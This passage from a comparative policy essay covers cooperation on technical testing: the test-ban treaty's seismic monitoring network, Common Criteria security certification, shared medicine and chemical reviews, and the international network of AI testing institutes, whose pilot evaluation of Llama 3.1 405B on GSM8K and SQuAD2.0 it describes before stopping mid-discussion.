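Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994, while the third test was in preparation. The conference had decided a month earlier that the negotiators should take the group's work into account. A committee of experts, many of them members of the group, drew up the monitoring system under Peter Marshall of Britain. Its list of 50 primary seismic stations came largely from the test network. *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995) explains that the group itself proposed the auxiliary stations, at a session in late 1995 held mainly for that purpose. Negotiators changed the group's list slightly and settled on 120 auxiliary stations.

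In its final report to the Conference on Disarmament, the group describes preparing for the transition by retiring stations that were not in the treaty plan and recruiting those that were. On 1 October 1996, a week after the treaty opened for signature, operators around the world changed the test network to match the one in the treaty, according to Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996). A new centre in Vienna took over the daily work in February 2000, using software that the United States donated.

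The treaty's International Monitoring System has 337 facilities:

- 170 seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary)
- 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, half of them also for radioactive gases
- 60 infrasound stations, which detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which detect sound in the oceans
- 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples

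By November 2021, 303 of these had passed certification. The system detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017.

Ringdal and colleagues see the principal design of 1978 in the finished system. They are right about the general arrangement, in which national stations feed an international centre that serves every member. But most of the details changed as computers improved and the Cold War ended. Continuous recordings replaced occasional ones, and a single centre replaced several. Governments, not the centre, still judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This rule suited countries with good intelligence of their own and left those without seismologists dependent on others.

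A rough comparison with the other three technologies suggests that two decades of seismic work were probably not necessary for a deal on monitoring. No international group had spent years on radioactive particles, infrasound or underwater sound, and the experts first had to explain to each other what these methods could do. The negotiators still agreed on all three networks in the same two and a half years. The seismic work made more difference to how soon the system worked. In 1995 the seismic network was already producing daily bulletins, while the treaty's first infrasound array began sending data to Arlington only in December 1999.

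### What the experts could not decide

For most of the group's life, states were not negotiating a test-ban treaty. American, British and Soviet talks in the late 1970s ended without agreement, and in 1984 the Geneva conference could not agree on a mandate for a committee to consider a ban. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when there was little or no political interest in one. That may be right, but it is difficult to test. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and negotiations followed soon afterwards. The end of the Cold War explains that timing better than anything the seismologists did, although by then they had a nearly complete design for a monitoring system to offer.

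American priorities also determined what Norway could do. In November 1993 Congress told the defence research agency to move away from developing arrays, partly because the technology had matured. NORSAR had to find other money to survive. The Norwegian foreign ministry turned down NORSAR's first request, then gave it a smaller contract under a programme on nuclear safety in the far north.

*30 years later* (2026), by the international doctors' group IPPNW, recounts that the conference could not reach consensus on the finished treaty, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can delay it indefinitely. All 44 were members of the conference and had nuclear reactors at the time.

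The US Senate rejected ratification in 1999. Opponents argued, among other things, that a country could hide small explosions, and the treaty bans even the smallest. Analysis of the third test's data suggested that the full network would detect events of about magnitude 4 almost everywhere outside remote oceans. A Soviet test of only 0.2 kilotons measured magnitude 4.1 on the small Norwegian array in 1988, so the system can detect fairly small explosions in hard rock. Setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the signal, though less at the high frequencies that newer instruments record. A test of a few tonnes could escape the network. The critics were right that the experts' system could not verify a complete ban, but any test it missed would have to be very small or well muffled.

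In 2021 the test-ban treaty still lacked eight of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, including those of the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, raising the number missing to nine. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that late in 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both deny. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the treaty organisation's release *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44. On 24 September 2026, the thirtieth anniversary of the first signatures, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted that the treaty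 had still not taken effect.

Governments have paid for and used the monitoring system anyway, and since 1998 only North Korea has carried out a confirmed nuclear test. But The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that funding difficulties threatened the monitoring. Members also cannot demand an inspection at the site of a suspicious event until the treaty enters into force.

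## Computer security evaluation: the Common Criteria and mutual recognition

Laboratories in many countries test whether products such as firewalls and smart cards are secure, and governments accept each other's certificates. In the test-ban network, by contrast, seismic stations send their recordings to one centre in Vienna, and every member gets the same analysis. Mutual recognition of certificates or test results also spares makers of medicines and chemicals some repeated tests. In computer security it depends on a shared standard, the Common Criteria, which North American and European governments began writing in 1993. The United States is the dominant power in this field because its government is a very large customer and its companies make many of the products.

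Suppose an evaluation costs $300,000 and a manufacturer wants to sell a firewall to ten governments. The manufacturer pays $3 million if each government insists on its own evaluation, but only $300,000 with mutual recognition. But the manufacturer also chooses the laboratory. If one country tests less thoroughly than the rest, manufacturers have a reason to go there, and the other nine governments have already promised to accept the result.

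### What a certificate covers

The product under test, called the "target of evaluation", is always a particular version with particular settings. The manufacturer writes a document called a "security target", which lists the product's security functions and how thoroughly the laboratory should check them. A certificate confirms that the product does what the security target claims, but not that it can resist every attack or that the claims are the ones a customer needs.

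Customers can influence the claims through a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole class of products, such as firewalls. Overbeek, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, expected groups of users with similar needs to write the profiles (*Common Criteria for IT Security Evaluation*, 1995). A manufacturer would then build a product to fit a profile and explain in the product's security target how it meets the requirements.

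The depth of the check is a separate matter, with seven assurance levels:

- At level 1, the laboratory tests the security functions against their description.
- Levels 2 and 3 add a look at the product's design, the manufacturer's own tests and the way it controls changes during development.
- Level 4 adds the detailed design and at least some of the source code.
- Levels 5 to 7 require increasingly mathematical descriptions of the design, and at level 7 a formal verification of it.

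A product at level 4 is not necessarily safer than one at level 2, because its manufacturer may have claimed fewer security functions.

The manufacturer hires and pays a commercial laboratory. A national certification body, usually part of a government security agency, licenses the laboratory, supervises the evaluation and issues the certificate.

### How three sets of criteria became one

The US Department of Defense published the first widely used criteria in 1983, in a document known as the Orange Book. It set out a fixed ladder of classes, each requiring certain security functions and a certain depth of checking. Engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, did the evaluations. A manufacturer needed a government sponsor to have a product evaluated and often waited two or three years for a result.

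France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain merged their national criteria into a European set, ITSEC, in 1990 and 1991. ITSEC separated a product's security functions from how thoroughly they were checked, let manufacturers write their own security targets, and left all but the highest-level evaluations to commercial laboratories. Manufacturers preferred it to the Orange Book. Laboratories and agencies completed about three evaluations a year in the 1980s and about 30 a year from 1994, only around five of which used the Orange Book.

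Canada published a draft of its own criteria in April 1992 and the final version in January 1993. According to a bulletin by NIST (1998), the American standards institute, the Canadian criteria combined the American and European approaches. Also in January 1993, NIST and the NSA issued a draft with a similar purpose, the Federal Criteria, which the bulletin calls "a second approach".

The American draft drew more than 20,000 comments from about 120 organisations. In June 1993 NIST and NSA held a workshop to discuss them and announced that they would write a common text with the Canadians and Europeans. *Federal Criteria for Information Technology Security Workshop Proceedings* (NIST and NSA, 1993) records that most participants wanted to keep the protection profile, which was new in the American draft, but thought that the draft represented the old Orange Book classes badly.

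The proceedings also name the six editors of the common text: two Americans and one each from France, Britain, Germany and Canada. None was Dutch, although the Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria History* lists the Netherlands among the six governments that developed the standard. The Dutch contribution therefore came mainly through ITSEC, from which the Common Criteria took the security target and the use of commercial laboratories. The Netherlands wrote ITSEC with three larger countries, and the surviving documents do not show which parts the Dutch wrote.

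Canada has a better claim. It had combined the American and European approaches before the Americans published their own attempt, and it had its own editor. But the Americans had also decided to combine them, so Canada did not have to persuade them, and the most distinctive new element of the Common Criteria came from the American draft. The clearest case of a dominant power changing its practice is the United States' move from government evaluators to commercial laboratories, in which it followed four European countries as a group.

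The editors released a draft in late 1994. The American scheme's *CC Documentation* dates version 1.0 to January 1996 and version 2.0, which became an international standard, to May 1998. Overbeek warned early on that shared criteria would not by themselves make two laboratories reach the same result, and that the laboratories also needed a common method of applying them. The same problem has arisen in joint tests of AI models. Overbeek thought the project had to align "minds" as well as texts, because the evaluating authorities had different habits.

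### Issuers and accepters

Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States signed the first recognition arrangement in October 1998. Route Fifty's *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria* (1998) reported that the agreement would eventually replace the Orange Book. Australia and New Zealand joined the next year. The Netherlands joined only in 2000, with Finland, Greece, Israel, Italy, Norway and Spain.

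Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. In January 2026 the Common Criteria Portal listed 18 of each. The issuers include the United States, France, Germany, Japan and India, but also Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Singapore, Malaysia and Qatar. A country that wants to become an issuer must let experts from existing issuers follow its work on an evaluation from beginning to end, and the management committee then votes on whether to approve the country. Issuers also review one another periodically. Their laboratories must meet ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds.

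Running a national scheme takes trained staff, and some countries that could run one have not thought it worthwhile. The Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* page records that Singapore left the arrangement in June 2015 because it could not staff its part properly. It came back a year later as an accepter and became an issuer in January 2019. New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, gave up its issuer status in 2021.

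Britain, one of the founders, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that few British manufacturers or customers wanted certificates. Britain's expertise had not declined, but the agency thought its specialists' time was better spent on other work. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates and helps write protection profiles.

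### One product in Ottawa

NetScaler, a device made by the American company Cloud Software Group, distributes web traffic among servers so that none is overloaded. The company took version 13.1 (build 37.201) to Lightship Security, a laboratory in Ottawa, for evaluation against the protection profile for network devices. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs Canada's scheme, described the evaluation in its certification report.

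The evaluators first read the design documents and user instructions and checked that the manufacturer's own tests covered every function in the specification. They then ran the tests that the profile requires and confirmed that the product used the encryption software the manufacturer claimed. Finally, on 31 October 2024, they searched public databases for known flaws in NetScaler and its components, such as the OpenSSL encryption library. They also ran automatic scanners and worked out possible attacks of their own. They found no flaw that an attacker could exploit in the intended setting, and finished the evaluation on 2 December.

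The profile assumes a narrow setting, in which nobody can physically tamper with the device and its administrators are trustworthy. It covers data that starts or ends at the device, such as passwords and logs, but not the traffic passing through it, which customers buy the device to handle. The report lists more than 40 features excluded from the evaluation, including the application firewall and most remote access functions. The certified configuration also excludes the graphical interface.

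The certificate still had commercial value. In *NetScaler 13.1-FIPS achieves NDcPP certification*, a post on the manufacturer's blog, Rajaraman and Raveendran (2025) announced that the Canadian centre and the American certifier, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), had approved the product. They wrote that US government agencies require NIAP certification from their suppliers. A Canadian laboratory can evaluate an American company's product, but the American certifier decides which certifications count for sales to the US government, the most valuable market.

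By 2026 the certified version was a later build, 37.241. Between May and October, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page carried four warnings about security flaws in it. Each time, the centre told users to install a newer build and added that "this version has not been Common Criteria certified". Some of the flaws may have been in features that the evaluators never examined, but customers still had to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. Manufacturers can apply for a shorter review of a changed product, but that review also takes time, and the fourth repair came only six weeks after the third.

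### Cost, delay and uneven laboratories

Manufacturers had made similar complaints for years. In the 2000s an evaluation often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the product could be obsolete before the paperwork was complete. Much of the money went into writing documents for the evaluators, which did not necessarily make the product safer. Open-source programmers had particular difficulty because the required documents suited companies that plan a product in stages and record each one.

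Critics pointed to the laboratories' incentives. A laboratory known for finding problems may lose customers to one that isn't, and the government supervising it may want its national laboratories to do well. Participants in the 1993 workshop had already worried that many laboratories in several countries would produce work of uneven quality. They hoped good protection profiles would help, because an expert group could then do much of the thinking once for a whole class of products.

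The worst known failure involved smart cards certified at a high assurance level. In 2017 researchers discovered that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys, which let an attacker calculate the secret key from the public one. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. According to the security target, the chips used a standard method of generating keys, but Infineon had used its own, which outside specialists had never examined. A German laboratory approved it, and the German certifier, BSI, issued certificates. Neither BSI nor its French counterpart revoked them. BSI held that it could withdraw a certificate only if it had issued it on a false basis, for instance on wrong evidence. It also held that every certificate loses value as attackers improve.

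This case is awkward for both sides of the later argument about reform. An experienced laboratory did a deep evaluation and still missed a serious flaw, but a shallow evaluation would have been even less likely to reveal it.

### The 2014 revision

Until 2014 members recognised certificates up to level 4. In September 2012 the management committee, under Dag Ströman of Sweden, announced a plan to raise the general security of certified products without making them much dearer or later to market. Twenty-six countries ratified a new arrangement on 8 September 2014. Members now have to recognise a certificate in only two cases:

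- The product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together. Such a profile can call for checks up to level 4.
- The evaluation is at level 1 or 2.

A level 4 certificate without a collaborative profile therefore counts only as level 2 in most other member countries. The arrangement allowed three years for the transition.

The change was meant to ensure that two laboratories evaluating the same product would get the same result. A general instruction to examine a design leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment, while a profile for one class of products can list the exact tests. But evaluators may then look less closely at whatever the list leaves out.

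The United States had moved in this direction first. NIAP stopped accepting evaluations that did not follow an approved profile, and required products to match the profile exactly, without extra claims. *As you like it*, a paper by the testing company atsec, says some national schemes were promoting exact conformance in 2011, a year before the committee announced its plan. About half of all evaluations used a profile in 2012, and the share later approached three-quarters.

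Ströman, a Swede, chaired the committee, but the reform resembled what the American government, the largest customer, was already doing. Manufacturers who wanted to sell to it had to use its profiles whatever the committee decided. Ströman's contribution was probably to get unanimous agreement from countries as different as India, Israel and Pakistan, and to give other governments and manufacturers a share in writing the profiles. He argued that without common requirements, manufacturers would have to certify the same product several times.

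Swedish specialists also worked with the German certifier to write the initial security requirements for database software, which they published for comment in October 2016. The finished profile followed in June 2020. Their expertise gave them modest influence in a framework whose main rule suited the United States.

### Europe's own scheme

European certifiers went further in recognising each other's certificates, under the SOG-IS agreement. According to Viou (2026), writing for the French forum CyberCercle, members generally recognised certificates up to level 4, and higher ones only in certain fields, such as smart cards and devices with secure casings. Several of Europe's largest chip and card companies worked in these fields, and certifiers in France, Germany and the Netherlands had long experience testing their products.

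The European Union has now turned this agreement into its own scheme, the EUCC. The European Commission states in the regulation that the scheme builds on the SOG-IS agreement, including its procedures and documents. Seventeen member states had used the agreement, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The new scheme is voluntary for manufacturers and has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how hard the evaluators look for weaknesses.

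atsec's *One year of EUCC* explains that the old national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. Private companies can now act as certifiers as well as laboratories. atsec is permitted to certify products up to the equivalent of level 5, and has approved its own laboratories in Sweden and Germany to work with it, subject to national authorisation. Private certification may shorten the queues, but it also brings the certifier closer to the businesses it supervises.

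The change gives agencies in smaller members such as Sweden and the Netherlands less freedom to run their national schemes as they like. But working methods that they helped to develop are now EU law and apply across a very large market.

EU certificates appear on the international portal, so the two systems are still connected. Members use the same standard differently, as the nearly 7,000 records in sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database show. On 1 June 2026, a French software package for electronic identity documents received an EU certificate at level 4 with additions, valid for five years. On the same day, an American network switch received a certificate at level 1, valid for two years. The French evaluators examined a small, stable product in depth, while the American approach suits equipment whose software changes every few months.

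### Trust between governments

In *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, Kallberg (2012) argued that the standard would struggle to become global because its framework was rigid, technology changed quickly and states were increasingly treating computer networks as a military domain. The last problem is the hardest to fix, because a government that accepts a foreign certificate relies on another state's agency, and the two states' interests may diverge in a conflict. Kallberg also objected that no permanent staff monitored whether members followed the rules, and that nobody controlled how a manufacturer built its product once it had the certificate.

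The worry is more than theoretical because Canada's certifier is a branch of its signals-intelligence agency, and the NSA manages the American one. Such agencies know a great deal about computer security partly because they break into other countries' systems. An agency that found a useful flaw during an evaluation might have a reason to keep quiet about it.

The Common Criteria arrangement grew from 26 members in 2014 to 36 in August 2025. Of the ten new members, only Poland and Qatar issue certificates. The other eight only accept certificates that other members issue. China and Russia have never joined.

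Mutual recognition requires only limited trust. Members accept a limited claim about a product, which another laboratory can check by repeating the tests in a public protection profile. They may refuse to accept a certificate for a product meant to protect classified information. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also tells buyers to consider a supplier's reputation and country of origin separately, because a certificate covers only part of the risk.

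Mutual recognition has worked despite the prediction that distrust would make it unworkable, but distrust still limits how much countries will recognise. The worldwide arrangement covers agreed profiles and shallow evaluations, and deeper recognition exists only among European states that already share laws and courts. Even there, governments do not expect technical tests to settle political doubts. A 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act, in a document from the Council of the European Union, would create a separate framework for suppliers controlled by "third countries posing cybersecurity concerns".

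## Medicines and chemicals: how smaller regulators share testing

Members of the Common Criteria accept each other's finished certificates. Medicines regulators seldom go that far, because each is responsible under its own law for what it allows on the market, but some share the work before a decision. In the Access Consortium, the regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom divide the review of a new medicine. For chemicals, an OECD system requires governments to accept safety tests from each other's laboratories. The United States and the European Union, which have the largest markets, dominate both fields.

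### One application, several reviewers

A company that wants to sell a new medicine sends the regulator a dossier in five modules:

1. national paperwork, including the proposed label
2. summaries of the evidence
3. chemistry and manufacturing
4. laboratory and animal studies
5. clinical trials in people

Medicines regulators normally each review the whole dossier for a new drug, but in a joint review they divide it between them. Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed what is now the Access Consortium in 2007. The consortium tried out a joint review in 2018 and admitted Britain in October 2020.

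According to Health Canada's *Access Consortium* (2021), a company tells the agencies of its plans at least three months before applying. It then applies to two or more of them at the same time, with the same data as far as possible, and the agencies decide who reviews what. In an example that Health Canada gives elsewhere, Canada reviews module 3 (quality), Australia reviews module 4 (nonclinical studies) and either of them reviews module 5 (clinical trials). The company cannot choose which agency reviews its clinical trials, whereas a manufacturer seeking a Common Criteria certificate picks its own laboratory.

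In the standard procedure, each agency has 90 days to assess its module and draft questions. The others then have 25 days to check the work. They can read the module themselves, add questions and carry out extra evaluations if their national rules require them. Around day 120, the company receives a single list of questions, with a prefix such as C or CH marking those that come only from Canada or Switzerland. The company has 30 or 60 days to answer. After a shorter second round, the joint work ends by day 255. The version history in the Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021) shows that only a pilot route for priority medicines has changed since then.

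Each agency then settles the label, consults its advisory committee if it needs to, and announces its own decision, usually by about day 300. A refusal in one country does not bind the others. The decisions are separate mainly because the five countries have different laws, especially on labelling. Separate decisions also make it less risky to rely on another agency's review, because an agency that doubts part of it can ask for more information and look again.

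### Whether medicines arrive sooner

Counts of joint approvals differ. *Industry Perceptions and Experiences with the Access Consortium* (Geraci, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 approved applications by June 2023. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports 60 new medicines approved by the end of 2023, and notes that no single public list exists. The higher figure may count a medicine once for each country that approved it, since 25 applications to two or three agencies each would produce about 60 approvals.

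The Australian regulator, the TGA, lists 40 work-sharing approvals between 2018 and January 2025, 11 of them for new uses of existing medicines. MHRA's *Access, new active substance and biosimilar work sharing initiatives* lists 13 British approvals between May 2022 and October 2025. Switzerland approved eight new medicines through work sharing in 2025, up from five in 2024, according to Swissmedic's *Authorisations of human medicinal products with a new active substance* (2026).

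Companies apply sooner when they use the joint procedure. They usually apply first to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For decisions made from 2019 to 2023, Skerritt and colleagues report that applications made through Access reached its agencies a median of 68 to 93 days after the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other applications. Reviews through Access were 102 days shorter in Switzerland and 86 days shorter in Singapore, but only 27 days shorter in Australia and 5 in Canada.

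The Swiss figures for 2025, from Swissmedic and Interpharma's *Executive Summary* (2026), show why the filing date matters more than the speed of the review:

| Route for new medicines | Median days from application to approval | Median days between FDA and Swiss applications | Median days between FDA and Swiss approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 395 | 79 | 128 |
| Reliance on an earlier foreign approval | 307 | 460 | 601 |
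| All routes | 392 | 405 | 485 |

Under reliance, the Swiss regulator bases some or all of its assessment on one that a trusted foreign agency has already finished. Its own review is quick, but companies apply so late that patients wait much longer than under Access. Access reviews were also faster than the standard Swiss procedure, which took 480 days. But the sample had only eight Access medicines, so the median review time can change a lot from year to year. It was 328 days in 2024. In 2025, Access was the only route that overran its time limits.

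Selection probably explains part of the difference in filing dates, because Access requires companies to apply in several countries at once and so attracts those already planning to do so. Access also has not changed the general pattern of companies applying later to smaller regulators. In 2025, the median delay after the first application anywhere was 569 days for Switzerland, 670 for Canada and 700 for Australia, compared with 69 for the European Medicines Agency, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026).

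Market size probably explains much of this, as a rival scheme, Project Orbis, suggests. The FDA leads Orbis's joint reviews of cancer medicines, and all five Access agencies take part. By early September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 medicines through Orbis, and 88 of them had also been approved by at least one partner. *Global Collaboration Post-Brexit* (Gassanova, Leong and Macaulay, 2025) found that Britain had approved 17 medicines through Orbis by November 2023 and four through Access. Orbis involves less joint review than these numbers suggest, because in its most common form the partner usually receives the application only after the FDA has approved the medicine.

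Geraci and colleagues surveyed 108 national branches of drug companies, 67 of which had never used Access. Of those 67, 39 percent worried that the agencies would reach different decisions and 37 percent found the process too complicated. Some mentioned that the American and European regulators were missing from Access. Almost two-thirds of all the branches wanted a framework more like Orbis. The agencies have since tried to make Access simpler to use. In March 2026 they agreed on a plan to improve work-sharing, which includes replying faster to companies that want to take part, and they are building a shared digital platform (MHRA, 2026).

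### Tests that every member must accept

In the 1970s the United States, Japan and the European Community passed laws that could require manufacturers to test a chemical for harm to people or wildlife. Such tests can take years and use many animals, and companies risked having to repeat them under slightly different instructions for each market. In 1981 the OECD therefore adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Unlike the Basel standards, the decision legally binds member countries. A government must accept a safety test from a laboratory in another member country if the laboratory followed two sets of rules.

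The first set is the OECD's test guidelines, of which there are more than 150. Each describes one experiment in detail, including the species or cells to use, the number of doses, the duration and what to measure.

The second set, the principles of good laboratory practice, covers how a laboratory organises and records its work. One named person is responsible for each study, staff who are not involved in the study check it, and the laboratory keeps the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the result years later. The United States led the group that wrote these principles and supplied FDA rules as the first draft. The FDA had written those rules after inspectors found that American laboratories, most notoriously Industrial Bio-Test, had submitted unreliable or invented results. The principles make fraud and carelessness easier to detect, but a laboratory can follow all of them and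 still run a badly designed experiment.

Each government inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. Inspectors from other countries periodically visit to check that the national inspectorate does this properly. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms, as Singapore, India, Brazil and South Africa have. One attraction is that their laboratories can then sell studies to companies that need them for the American or European market.

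Governments have to accept the data but not another country's conclusions. Two regulators can read the same study and disagree about whether to ban the chemical, and either can ask for further tests. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, roughly twice its 2010 estimate. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how many tests companies would otherwise have had to repeat.

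### A fish test from Switzerland

Any member can propose a new guideline. Experts nominated by governments then examine the evidence that the method works, and the national coordinators must agree on the text. A test on fish cells is an example of what a small country can achieve through this process.

Laboratories have traditionally tested how poisonous a chemical is to fish by keeping live fish in water with different concentrations of it for four days and counting the deaths. A full test uses at least 42 fish. Researchers at Eawag, the Swiss federal institute for water research, developed an alternative that uses rainbow trout gill cells, which Canadian scientists had first grown as a permanent culture in the 1990s. The laboratory exposes the cells to the chemical for 24 hours and adds three fluorescent dyes that show whether the cells' metabolism and membranes still work. For most of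 the 35 chemicals in an early study, the concentration that damaged the cells was within a factor of five of the one that killed fish.

The OECD also needed to know whether other laboratories would get the same results. Six laboratories in Europe and North America tested six chemicals, and their results largely agreed. Switzerland and Norway led the project at the OECD, which adopted the method as Test Guideline 249 in June 2021.

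Switzerland had the gill-cell test early, and the adopted guideline describes that method. No large country had to give up a competing design. It is less certain how much regulators in the large markets will use the test. They must accept the data as valid, but Switzerland cannot stop them from asking for a test on live fish as well. The guideline does not present the cell test as a complete replacement, because gill cells can miss, for example, some poisons that act on the nervous system.

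### Capacity and authorship

Access increases a small agency's capacity by dividing the assessment work. If three agencies share three main modules, each can assess one in depth and check the other two, instead of assessing all three in depth. The published results are in calendar days rather than staff hours, so it is hard to say how much work this saves.

Sharing reviews through the Access Consortium has given the agencies little say in writing the standards they apply. Each agency assesses its module under its own national guidelines, but these largely follow the technical guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Regulators and industry associations from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded the ICH in 1990, and *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* lists the FDA and the European Commission among its founding regulatory members. The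 five-module dossier is also an ICH format. Some of the consortium's methods come from Europe too. Health Canada (2024) says that the Access scheme for generic medicines, in which one agency does the main review for all, is based on the EU's decentralised procedure.

The five agencies wrote their own rules for working together, and the consortium has a working group on cooperation within ICH, where several of the agencies are now members. This may help them influence future guidelines. But writing guidelines and sharing reviews are separate activities, and *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* also treats them separately. A long list of joint approvals does not show that the agencies influenced the guidelines.

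The OECD system reduces a small regulator's workload less than Access does in one respect: the regulator doesn't have to demand new tests, but it still needs toxicologists to interpret the data. However, the OECD system gives a country that has a good method and is willing to wait several years a way to write part of the international rules. This is because OECD members promise to accept each other's data, which they can do only if they first agree on how to do the tests. Access agencies share the assessment of a particular medicine, so they don't need to change the underlying guidelines.

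Both arrangements work because national laws require companies to supply the evidence. A company needs a licence to sell a new medicine in any of the five Access countries, and it must provide trial results to get one. Joining an Access review is voluntary, but a company that declines must still send its evidence to each agency separately. EU law requires safety data for most chemicals that a company makes or imports in amounts of a tonne or more a year. American law requires extensive data for pesticides and lets the government order tests on many other chemicals. Government institutes that test AI models, by contrast, largely depend on companies' goodwill to see the evidence.

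Even where the law requires applicants to supply data, companies can choose not to apply. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports on a study by Papanicolas and colleagues of 241 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European regulator approved between 2014 and 2018. Companies applied first to the FDA for 70 percent of these drugs, to Canada for 1 percent and to Australia for none. By the end of 2022, the FDA had approved 98 percent of the drugs and Australia 63 percent.

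## The international network of AI safety institutes: its joint tests and guidance

Unlike medicines regulators, most government bodies that test AI cannot demand evidence. Ten of these bodies cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which has published three joint testing exercises and one guidance document. They began their joint work with models that anyone can download. Singapore and Britain had leading roles in all three exercises. The guidance builds mainly on an American draft, but some of its most specific advice comes from British work.

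### Ten members and a change of name

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began that November at a meeting in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and helping other countries take part.

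The United States was the network's first chair, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. South Korea made the largest pledge, $7.2 million over four years.

The members differ widely in funding, structure and legal power. Britain's institute grew out of a task force with £100 million, Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million in 2024. France's institute coordinates existing public laboratories and agencies. Kenya's has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no public record of computing power reserved for it. The EU's member, the AI Office, has the strongest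 legal position because it belongs to the European Commission, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them.

The two best-known members faced doubts from the start. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) pointed to concerns about the American institute's future and signs that Britain would not force developers to submit models for testing. Both institutes survived but dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST.

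The International Network of AI Safety Institutes took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the Network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, and argued that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described the change favourably, as a turn towards rigorous and comparable methods. The news service MLex noted the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

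The official explanation is plausible, because the joint exercises were about method from the beginning. But the aims may have changed too. In 2024 the members wrote of understanding risks and minimising harm, while in February 2026 the American member described its own aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The first guidance document also leaves out tests of safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help), although the second joint exercise was largely about them. Later guidance may cover them.

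### The pilot: one model, three results

In October and November 2024, teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. They used well-known public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Two of these were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but this did not matter much because the teams wanted to compare their own procedures.

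One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The scores still differed, at 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 percent in the British test and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean test.

The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the gap came from two technical settings. One was the limit on response length, which can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. The other was how the software extracted the final answer from the text, since a correct solution counts as wrong if the software doesn't find it. Once the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

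On the second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which the passage does not answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the words in the model's answer that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct words that it gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

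Suppose the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "city of Paris". Recall is 1 because the answer includes the one correct word, but precision is 1/3 because the other two words are extra. This gives an F1 of 0.5, so a correct answer can lose half the marks for being wordy. The model scored 73.3 with the British team's prompt, which gave basic instructions without examples, and 77.5 with Singapore's, which gave basic instructions and four examples. The Americans spent more time on their prompt, which gave detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7.

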